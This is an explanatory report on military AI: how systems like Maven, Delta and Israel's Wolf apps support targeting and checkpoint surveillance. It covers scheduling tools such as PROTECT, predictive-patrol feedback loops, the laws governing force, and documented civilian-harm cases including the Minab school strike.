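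This makes the usual labels for whole systems rather unhelpful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, alongside Israel's Gospel and Lavender as examples of AI decision support, though they acknowledge that the systems differ substantially. Tollast and colleagues mention another Ukrainian platform, Avengers, together with Maven, which NATO also uses. For oversight, whether a person or a model identified a target matters more than which platform displayed it. A map could show the source of the identification beside each symbol.

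Artillery work already relies on several kinds of evidence. A counter-battery radar locates a gun that has just fired by tracking its shells in flight and calculating where they came from. Ground surveillance radar can detect vehicles and people on foot dozens of kilometres away, potentially hundreds at a time, but Tollast and colleagues stress that someone must still identify them visually. Radio signals need more interpretation. Some Russian headquarters use satellite links in a particular frequency band, so a signal in that band may lead staff to send a drone to check. If the drone confirms that a headquarters is there, staff can add it to a list of high-payoff targets.

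Signals reveal targets that move between satellite passes, but direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range, and an enemy can easily set up false radio and radar emissions to draw fire or waste an observer's time. Tollast and colleagues therefore expect targeting cells to need images from aircraft or satellites before a strike, except in remote, unpopulated areas. Those sensors will be in heavy demand. Tollast and colleagues estimate that the headquarters and supply units of one full-strength Russian army in the field would present at least 40 to 45 potential targets, and Russia's 6th Army alone has 170 drone crews.

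POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes Britain's Digital Targeting Web as a series of interconnected systems still in development. According to the UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), it will combine information from many sources into shared pictures in near real time, and will also support automation and machine learning. Britain could build the shared picture and still leave identification to people.

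Defence officials seem to want more automation. Tollast and colleagues found the phrase "automation by default, human by exception" among the strategic principles in slides for a March 2026 industry day. They also describe how a drone could check an object detected by satellite and send its coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involved. If the guns then fired without a person deciding to fire them, the whole chain would be an autonomous weapon system.

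The pressure to automate targeting comes from the number of targets. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, argues that the alliance cannot attack hundreds of targets a day and needs to redesign its targeting completely. One European general spoke to interviewers of wanting to identify 3,000 a day. NATO armies facing Russia would have good reason to worry about being too slow. But false targets add as much to a daily total as real ones, and RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* notes that the British programme has few measures of its outcomes.

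### Matching weapons to targets

After a commander approves several targets, staff decide what to use on each. This is called weapon–target assignment. People turned to computers for it long before the current interest in AI because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of weapons and targets. Ten weapons can be paired with ten targets, one each, in 3,628,800 ways.

Israel's Fire Factory assigns munitions for air raids. Three months before the war in Gaza began, Bloomberg's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) reported that it uses data on approved targets to calculate munition loads, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. A separate system recommended the targets. The Japan Times (2023), citing an Israeli military official, reported that human operators approve both the individual targets and the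 raid plans. As described, Fire Factory does not need to infer what a target is, so if a family home is wrongly listed as a command post, the software will still calculate a munition load for it.

The assignment itself involves a choice about civilians. Suppose, in an invented case, that staff have two options for the warehouse. Option A is a salvo of large shells, with an expected military value of 9 and an expected civilian harm of 3. Option B is one small guided round, with an expected value of 7 and an expected harm of 0.5. The software ranks the options by a simple formula:

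score = expected military value − (weight × expected civilian harm)

| Weight on civilian harm | Score of A | Score of B | Software picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | A |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | Tie |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | B |

The software selects the salvo when the weight on harm is below 0.8 and the guided round when it is above 0.8. Data about the warehouse cannot show which side of 0.8 is right, because the weight expresses how much military value someone is willing to give up to spare civilians. A person has to set the weight and answer for it. Leaving the field blank is also a decision if the software treats a blank as zero. The software's ranking cannot settle whether the attack is lawful, because the proportionality rule is not a weighted sum.

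Someone could also change the result by changing a scale instead of the weight. If staff begin to score military value out of 20 instead of 10, A's value becomes 18 and B's becomes 14. With the weight still at 1, A now wins by 15 to 13.5. An auditor would therefore need the scales as well as the weight. The result also depends on which options are listed. Holding fire has a value of 0 and a harm of 0, but if nobody includes it, the software will recommend an attack even when every attack has a negative score.

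The same calculation can hide uncertainty about what the building is. Suppose that destroying a real ammunition store with the salvo is worth 11, and that the register's 0.82 is a true probability. The expected value is then about 9, so the 18% chance that the building is something else only lowers the value of shelling it by about 2. Under the targeting procedure, staff should resolve that uncertainty before they compare weapons. Software that includes it in the value makes it hard to see when they have skipped this step.

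With many targets, the best overall plan may not use the best weapon on each. If only one guided round is left and the software assigns it to a bridge, the warehouse gets the large shells. An officer reviewing the warehouse alone would see a more harmful choice and no reason for it. Stock records can have the same effect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting will exhaust artillery ammunition sooner, and propose AI tools to plan resupply, but much of the data those tools would need is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If an outdated spreadsheet shows no guided rounds, the software will not offer one as an option for the warehouse.

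Public descriptions of Maven do not show how it weighs civilian harm when ranking weapons. The demonstrations that CSIS describes compare weapons by time, distance and fuel, and RUSI lists estimates of civilian harm as a separate AI-assisted task. If the ranking comes first, a user sees a preferred weapon before seeing the harm it is likely to cause civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now emphasises civilian protection, so the company may be giving the issue more prominence. Even if a vendor provides a setting for the weight given to civilian harm, the armed forces have to decide what that weight should be.

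### Ukraine's points for verified hits

In Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, officials set the weights deliberately and announce many of the changes. Units earn points for hits on Russian soldiers and equipment and spend them on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market. Staff confirm the hits in Delta, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. The programme distributes future weapons according to past results, which gives crews a reason to prefer some targets to others. It does not choose a drone for a particular target.

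The values have changed with the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in August that a tank was worth only 8 points and a drone pilot 25. The next month the government doubled the points for Russian personnel, as Russia was relying more on small groups of infantry. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the government made jet-powered attack drones worth five times as much as the ordinary propeller-driven type. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also gives extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems (*Updated e-Points system*).

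Laichter reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year, and that more than 400 units received around 500,000 drones, robots and other systems. The shop supplements central supply and has an advantage over it, because the ministry sets priorities while each unit buys what suits its crews. Units that fight well get more equipment. The ministry also publishes a ranking of units by points, which gives them another reason to earn points.

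A unit must submit at least two videos for each claim, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). This is better evidence of a hit than most strike assessments can offer, but units gather it for a reward and it is judged after the event. In one video described by the newspaper, a Russian soldier sees the drone at the last moment, throws up his hands and starts to run. The reporter reads this as panic. Proof of the hit does not settle the legal question of whether he could have been trying to surrender. The full table of point values is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a unit is penalised for harming a civilian.

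## Coordinating patrols and checkpoints

The patrol leader with the warehouse on her map approves no strikes, but she decides where to go, whom to stop and which roads to avoid, and a register can influence each of these decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Grand-Clément (2023) suggests that decision-makers may find AI less controversial in tasks that come before target selection, partly because it is less visible there. She also asks whether human control applies to tasks that people consider "low risk". Patrols carry rifles and stop people, so planning one can be riskier than it looks.

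Patrol software has several uses. Incident prediction uses records of past attacks or crimes to estimate where the next ones will happen, and a bad prediction sends soldiers to a quiet street. Recognition compares a face, a number plate or an identity card with stored entries, and a false match can lead soldiers to arrest the wrong person. Scheduling assigns patrols to places and times, which requires no information about individuals. A bad schedule leaves a site unguarded or lets an attacker learn the timetable.

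### A schedule without suspects

The US Coast Guard began using a scheduler called PROTECT in the Port of Boston in April 2011. The Coast Guard has too few boats to guard every site, and an attacker can watch the patrols before choosing a target. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds. The Coast Guard assigns probabilities to its patrols instead of following a fixed timetable, so an attacker can learn how often boats visit a site but not whether one will be there at a given time.

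An invented example shows why this helps. One boat can guard either an oil terminal, worth 10 to an attacker, or a ferry dock, worth 5, and it stops any attack where it is present. If the boat is always at the terminal, the attacker attacks the dock and gains 5. If the boat divides its time equally, the attacker attacks the terminal and gains 5 on average. If the boat spends a share *p* of its time at the terminal, the attacker can expect to gain 10(1 − *p*) there and 5*p* at the dock. The two expected gains are equal when *p* is two-thirds, and each is then about 3.3.

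PROTECT handles a more complicated version. Risk analysts gave each site in the port a value that reflected possible deaths, injuries and economic damage. The software groups nearby sites into patrol areas and lists the circuits a boat could complete in the time available, including what the crew would do in each area. Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker. If an activity stops an attack with probability *A*, then

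payoff = *A* × reward for stopping the attack + (1 − *A*) × penalty for failing to stop it

With a reward of 150, a penalty of −50 and an *A* of 0.5, the payoff is 50. The software calculates how often to use each circuit, then picks the patrols and their starting times at random.

PROTECT assumes that attackers favour better targets but make mistakes, whereas earlier systems assumed that they always pick the best target. A single number sets how often attackers make mistakes. The team did not know the true number, so it chose the one that gave the best average result across a range that Coast Guard experts considered plausible. In simulations, the resulting schedule did better across that range than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. This result supports the mathematics, but simulations can't show how a real attacker would behave.

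The Coast Guard also compared real patrols before and after it began using PROTECT. Before, visits peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and crews did not consistently visit the more valuable areas more often. Afterwards, the weekly dip disappeared and coverage of those areas became steadier. A team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats.

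The patrol data are good evidence that the schedule became less predictable. The rise in reports is weaker evidence, because crews received new guidance on how to patrol at about the same time and may have found more by looking more carefully. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports that PROTECT had spread to New York, Los Angeles and other ports, but also states that TRUSTS, used on the Los Angeles metro, was the only system of this family "truly evaluated in the field". *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later account by PROTECT's developers, still relies on the Coast Guard's comparison.

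Users sometimes mistook the randomness for a fault. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test and asked whether the program was broken. If software draws 60 starting times at random from 24 hours, about two of those hours will go unused. The developers eventually prepared a layman's briefing on probability.

### Faces at the checkpoint

The Washington Post (2021) described Blue Wolf, a phone app for Israeli soldiers in the occupied West Bank, from the accounts of six former soldiers. A soldier photographs a Palestinian, and the app looks for a matching profile. If it finds one, it flashes yellow if the soldier is to detain the person, red if the soldier is to arrest them immediately, or green if the soldier is to let them pass. One of the soldiers said the app's database was a reduced version of a larger one, Wolf Pack, which has profiles of virtually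 every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family histories, education and a security rating.

Patrols supplied many of the photographs. In 2020, units competed to take the most, for prizes such as a night off. One former soldier said his unit was expected to take at least 1,500 in a week. OECD's *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022), a summary of press reports, gives a quota of at least 50 people per shift. Such quotas fill a database with whoever is on the street when a patrol passes, including children and the elderly.

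Red Wolf does a similar job at checkpoints in Hebron. According to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), its cameras photograph people as they enter, and the system compares their faces with its records. It adds anyone who is not already in them, without their consent, and may refuse them passage. Soldiers can match a new face to an identity card until the system recognises the face unaided. Palestinians are the only residents of that part of the city who have to use these checkpoints.

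Breaking the Silence, a veterans' group, interviewed a reservist who had operated Red Wolf, and New Israel Fund, which supports the group, published the interview. His account was less dramatic. He said green meant the person could continue through the security check. Yellow meant the system had not identified the person, and the soldier had to call headquarters. Red meant the person was wanted, and the soldier had to lock down the checkpoint. He said he had never seen a yellow or a red, and that wanted people used gaps elsewhere. On Blue Wolf, yellow reportedly means "detain", so a soldier who moved from one system to the other could easily misread it.

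It is unclear how far either system is a behavioural register. A red light may only show that an intelligence officer has ordered an arrest. The security rating could be an inferred score, but the published accounts do not explain who or what sets it, and a soldier at a turnstile probably can't tell.

The apps can save time. Before Blue Wolf, soldiers had to call an operator who could search Wolf Pack, and Breaking the Silence told Amnesty International that Palestinians often waited a very long time for the answer. But one activist said soldiers' behaviour "suddenly" changed after they scanned a face, "because they see all the information". Much of the soldiers' testimony reached both the newspaper and Amnesty through Breaking the Silence, which opposes the occupation. Amnesty also interviewed residents, two of whom had passed or been identified without showing a card.

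Official replies have been brief. The military told The Washington Post that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. It declined to discuss its capabilities, though it had already mentioned Blue Wolf in a recruitment brochure. Israel had not answered Amnesty's letter of 19 April 2023 when Amnesty's report came out. COGAT, the Israeli defence body that runs civil affairs in the territories, confirmed in Israel Hayom's *Israel invests in high tech upgrades at West Bank crossings* (2019) that a crossing used facial recognition, but would not describe the database.

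In November 2026 the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The military declined to comment. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* adds that the documents do not show what accuracy thresholds or human checks applied, or whether a match was the deciding factor in any arrest.

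### When patrols write the record

Patrols use a register and add to it, which can make a chance difference in the early data permanent. Suppose two districts have the same true rate of incidents, but one has 6 on record and the other has 4. The commander sends every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrols log 5 incidents there each week. Nobody looks in the other district, so its record does not change.

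| After week | District A | District B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 89% |
| 10 | 56 | 4 | 93% |

District A looks fourteen times as dangerous as District B in the table, even though every entry is accurate and an auditor checking each logged incident would find no errors.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that a milder rule has a similar effect. In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, chosen at random in proportion to the districts' recorded incidents, and each incident found adds one to that district's record. If the true rates are equal, each district's share of visits settles at a level that depends on the starting records and luck. If District A starts with 6 recorded incidents and District B with 4, District A will receive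 60% of the visits on average in the long run, but District B has about a one in four chance of ending up with most of them. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all the time in the district with the higher rate.

Lum and Isaac (2016) had earlier found this pattern in a simulation using PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, and drug-crime data from Oakland, California. Ensign and colleagues reused the data. One district had about 1.3 times as much estimated drug crime as another, so it should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but their model eventually sent every patrol there.

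The researchers propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols find, with a larger share discarded in the places patrols visit most. Suppose 100 patrols are split 60 to 40 between two districts with equal incident rates, and half the patrols in each find an incident. They log 30 incidents in the first district and 20 in the second. If the software keeps 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, 12 remain from each, and the records correctly show equal rates. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its simulated patrols stayed near the correct shares, although the results remained noisy.

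Reports from residents help because they do not depend on where patrols go. In the simulations, they reduced the distortion but removed it only when the researchers also corrected the patrol data. That correction requires some patrols in every district. Under the all-or-nothing rule in the table, it would discard everything found in District A, and the records would stay at 6 and 4 forever.

All of this evidence comes from models of policing that assume officers find incidents, and residents report them, at the true rate. Both assumptions are less reliable for military patrols, because people may not report anything to soldiers they fear, and a patrol can attract the attack that it then records. Avoiding a place causes a different problem, because if every patrol goes round the warehouse due to its label, no soldier will see that it holds grain. PROTECT, as its designers described it, avoids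 the loop because it sets patrol frequencies from the value of the sites, not from what crews found there. But it won't adjust to a new danger until someone changes the values.

### What a patrol may lawfully do

Most of what a patrol does falls outside the rules on attacks. Stopping a car, searching it and detaining the driver are closer to police work, and stricter rules on force usually apply. In occupied territory, the Hague Regulations of 1907 require the occupying power to restore and maintain public order as far as possible. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows it to take necessary security measures, but it may intern residents only for imperative reasons of security. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary detention and arbitrary interference with privacy. The International Court of Justice found in 2004 that the Covenant applies to Israel's conduct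 in the occupied territories, but Israel disputes this.

Under the UN's 1990 principles for law enforcement, officers may fire at a person only to counter an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a similarly grave danger, and only if lesser means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Proportionality in law enforcement requires the officer to weigh the force against the threat and to take the suspect's life into account, whereas harm to an enemy fighter does not count under the proportionality rule for attacks.

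Surveillance can be unlawful even if nobody is detained. Amnesty International argues that searching a database to identify any face that passes is mass surveillance and can never comply with human rights law. It also finds that the Hebron systems violate the rights to privacy, free movement and equality, as part of what it calls apartheid, an accusation Israel rejects. A less absolute test would be whether recording everyone's face is necessary and proportionate for finding the few who are wanted. The reservist never saw a red light, which is slight evidence that it isn't necessary, though a checkpoint might still deter people it never catches. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to keep data gathered in breach of human rights out of any system that contributes to the use of force. That would stop an unlawfully taken checkpoint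 photograph from later being used to help select a target.

Suppose the patrol stops a truck in a quiet occupied town. The driver's score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.75, but he is unarmed and answers questions. The score may be a reason to check his papers and, if the local rules allow it, search the truck. Detaining him requires a specific ground that someone can later review, and a score that nobody present can explain is a poor ground. Shooting him would be unlawful at any score because he threatens nobody, and driving away would not by itself make it lawful.

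In a village where the army is fighting, the answer could be different. The 0.91 does not show whether the driver is an enemy fighter, but if he is, the rules on attack may allow soldiers to shoot him even though he poses no threat at that moment, unless he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must capture him if they safely can.

In either place, a soldier who reasonably believes that the driver is about to draw a gun may fire in self-defence. The score can affect how the soldier interprets a sudden movement, although it is not evidence that the driver has a gun. An investigator would therefore need a record of what was on the soldier's screen as well as an account of what the driver did.

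## How errors arise and what is known of civilian harm

If the soldier fires and the driver turns out to be a grain merchant, the investigator must find where the mistake began. A register can go wrong in at least four ways, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss the others.

### Four kinds of error

A *false match* attaches a record to the wrong person or object. For example, a phone that visited enemy positions might belong to a driver's cousin, but the software links it to the driver because he once borrowed it.

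In a *wrong category* error, the software or the analyst has the right object but misjudges what it is. For example, the trucks at the warehouse carry grain, and they come after dark because the road is safer then. People also make this error without AI. The legal site Lawfare describes a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 on people whom the military had misidentified. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

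A *stale entry* was true once. The warehouse did hold shells, but the last of them left a month ago.

A *correct entry wrongly used* is accurate, but someone draws a conclusion it doesn't support. For example, the register correctly records that the driver delivers to the warehouse, and a soldier takes this as proof that the driver is a fighter.

These errors add to the false flags that even a good model produces when it searches a large population for a small group. One error can also cause another. Suppose the night deliveries alone would give the warehouse a score of 0.60. The borrowed phone seems to show that a driver has enemy contacts, which raises the score to 0.82, above the 0.75 threshold. The false match has now put the warehouse in the wrong category. The software then raises the driver's score because he visits a probable ammunition store. An officer who opens both entries sees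 two findings that seem to support each other, although both depend on the same phone.

The artillery staff ask for a drone, which films trucks arriving after dark. They treat the footage as confirmation, but grain trucks would look the same. If the merchants then leave and a displaced family moves in, the entry also becomes out of date. A new daytime picture might show the family, but someone would have to check the records that the software joined to discover that the phone was borrowed.

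### The school at Minab

The strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, is the best-documented recent case of an outdated entry. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school.

Published death tolls for the Minab school strike range from about 150 to at least 175. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 within two weeks of the strike. PressTV, an Iranian state outlet, gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), and Lawfare gives at least 175.

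President Trump said on 7 March, without providing evidence, that Iran had struck the school. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said the next day that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to the United States. The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. In an Associated Press reconstruction that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in July, an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

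The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, which it no longer was. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes how the error went uncorrected. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database's core, a system called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

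Two further checks could have caught the error. One is target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone started it. The other check is a final review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers who see an anomaly would normally send the target for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Newer images showed added walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who had only the older images, reportedly from seven years earlier, would have had little reason to ask for the comparison.

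Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that humans were to blame and that AI was unlikely to have made the error. The compound probably came from a target list the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Minab is a poor test of a behavioural register because nobody has shown that software inferred the building's function from anyone's behaviour.

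AI's contribution is disputed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. These accounts could all be true if the software selected and ranked entries from an existing list. It could then have given an old error on that list a new priority, making the entry look more current than it was.

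Reports in September 2026 gave AI a larger role in the strike on an Iranian school. They trace to a single Bloomberg investigation, which cited officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. A Russian summary, Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), lists outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite imagery and excessive trust in AI as causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds staffing cuts. Its headline overstates the finding, since the article describes over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

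The full findings remain unpublished. The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it, according to a report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that lawmakers publicly demanded the document on 13 July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed further Bloomberg reporting that the document had been almost finished for months and that officials would withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it.

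### Human error at higher speed

The March and September accounts are compatible, because people can create a false entry and fail to correct it, and others can then trust software that passes it on. "Human error, not AI" therefore seems to explain where the entry came from, but it may not explain why nobody caught it. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, though the later one draws on officials who took part in the review.

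A broader concern is that fast systems spread old errors even when they add no new ones. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies existing military tasks. In the same article, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target.

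Suppose that one in every hundred entries on a target list is out of date. A force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day will hit about ten outdated entries before anyone has studied the results. A force that strikes 50 a day will hit its first outdated entry after about two days, and can then recheck the rest of the list. The slower pace helps only if the force examines what it has hit. Lewis thinks assessing the effects of operations matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because a military that doesn't do so cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

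The argument applies better to the whole campaign than to Minab. The school was hit on the first day, and a slower campaign that opened with the same compound would have hit it too, unless the pace had left time for vetting. But by O'Connor's count, US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. If a small share of the other entries were as old as the one for Minab, there may have been other such mistakes.

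### Maven's arrival in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm in general. Shabibi (2026) tries to examine this over a longer period in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military introduced Project Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

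Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

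Much of the rise in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes would account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

Looser rules could explain some or all of those 19. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive also let US Africa Command (AFRICOM) kill anyone it judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas for most of Obama's presidency suspected members had to pose a threat to the United States. The looser rules covered only about the last nine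 months of the "before" period but all of the "after" period. Bot Mutiny also reports that lower-ranking commanders became able to approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors.

Chance could also explain the higher toll per strike. "One in seven" of 64 strikes is about nine, and "one in five" of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap that wide would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

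The higher tempo is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting. If it worked, it caused some of the additional strikes. But the looser rules would also have produced more strikes, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A better test would compare the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months that followed. The military has not said which strikes used Maven, so even this test would show only what happened after it came to the country.

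The death counts depend on method. Airwars' minimum figures for the two periods add up to 104, while its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign, counting only deaths that the US has confirmed or that two or more credible sources reported. The new analysis seems to count more widely. US forces had confirmed only five civilian deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded 45 air and drone strikes in 2018, with between 2 and 11 civilians reported killed, according to figures in Airwars' *Somalia*. Better local reporting in the later period could create a rise in the count, but a wide definition applied equally to both periods would not do so by itself.

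In The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this finding for Somalia, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's part in one strike became public only after seven years. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat.

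Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the error came when someone treated a vehicle near a raid as hostile. The entry was correct but wrongly used. If the software had also marked the vehicle as hostile, it would have miscategorised it as well. In either case, the men might have got home if the detector had been less capable. Better detection reduces harm only if the people who receive the detections can also tell who is in the vehicle.

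### How AI could reduce harm

The Minab strike can also be used to argue for more AI. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and Albergotti suggests that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Software can run such searches on every entry in a target list, including those nobody has opened for years. Some targeting experts want it to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. A behavioural register might also help, since children arriving every morning are a pattern of life that does not fit a naval facility.

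False alarms do far less harm when AI checks targets for signs of civilian use than when it searches for targets. Suppose a program checks 1,000 targets for civilian use and raises 50 false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to review, staff spend a little over eight hours on them. Fifty false alarms from a program that looks for fighters could lead to fifty deaths. Missing a school is dangerous in both cases, so the checking program would have to supplement human checks instead of replacing them.

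Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply included no figures.

The available accuracy figures are discouraging but old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. According to Manson, the first models scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Computer vision has improved since then, and the figures cover only the recognition of objects, not judgements about people.

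Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which sometimes cause terrible accidents but which he believes have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. AI-assisted targeting could also turn out to make fewer deadly errors than people do, but the case for self-driving cars rests on counts of miles and crashes, and no comparable figures are public for AI-assisted strikes. Albergotti also concedes that automation allows more strikes and, in the worst case, could make deadly errors at scale.

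### The missing record of AI's part in strikes

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away and whose remains were identified by his brother.

Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. Together, these statements seemed to make him the first civilian killed in an AI-assisted strike whose death the US had acknowledged, as the title of Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) suggests.

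When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The first statement offers little reassurance if the second is true, because investigators would find no indication of AI if nobody had recorded its use. It is also possible that the car was a lawful target and al-Rawi a bystander, in which case the mistake was in judging who was nearby rather than in identifying the target.

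Official inquiries, as currently conducted, are unlikely to settle such questions. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target. An inquiry can also acknowledge civilian deaths but find that the attack complied with standard procedures, as the Pentagon did after a 2018 strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child, according to a report published by the Pulitzer Center (2023).

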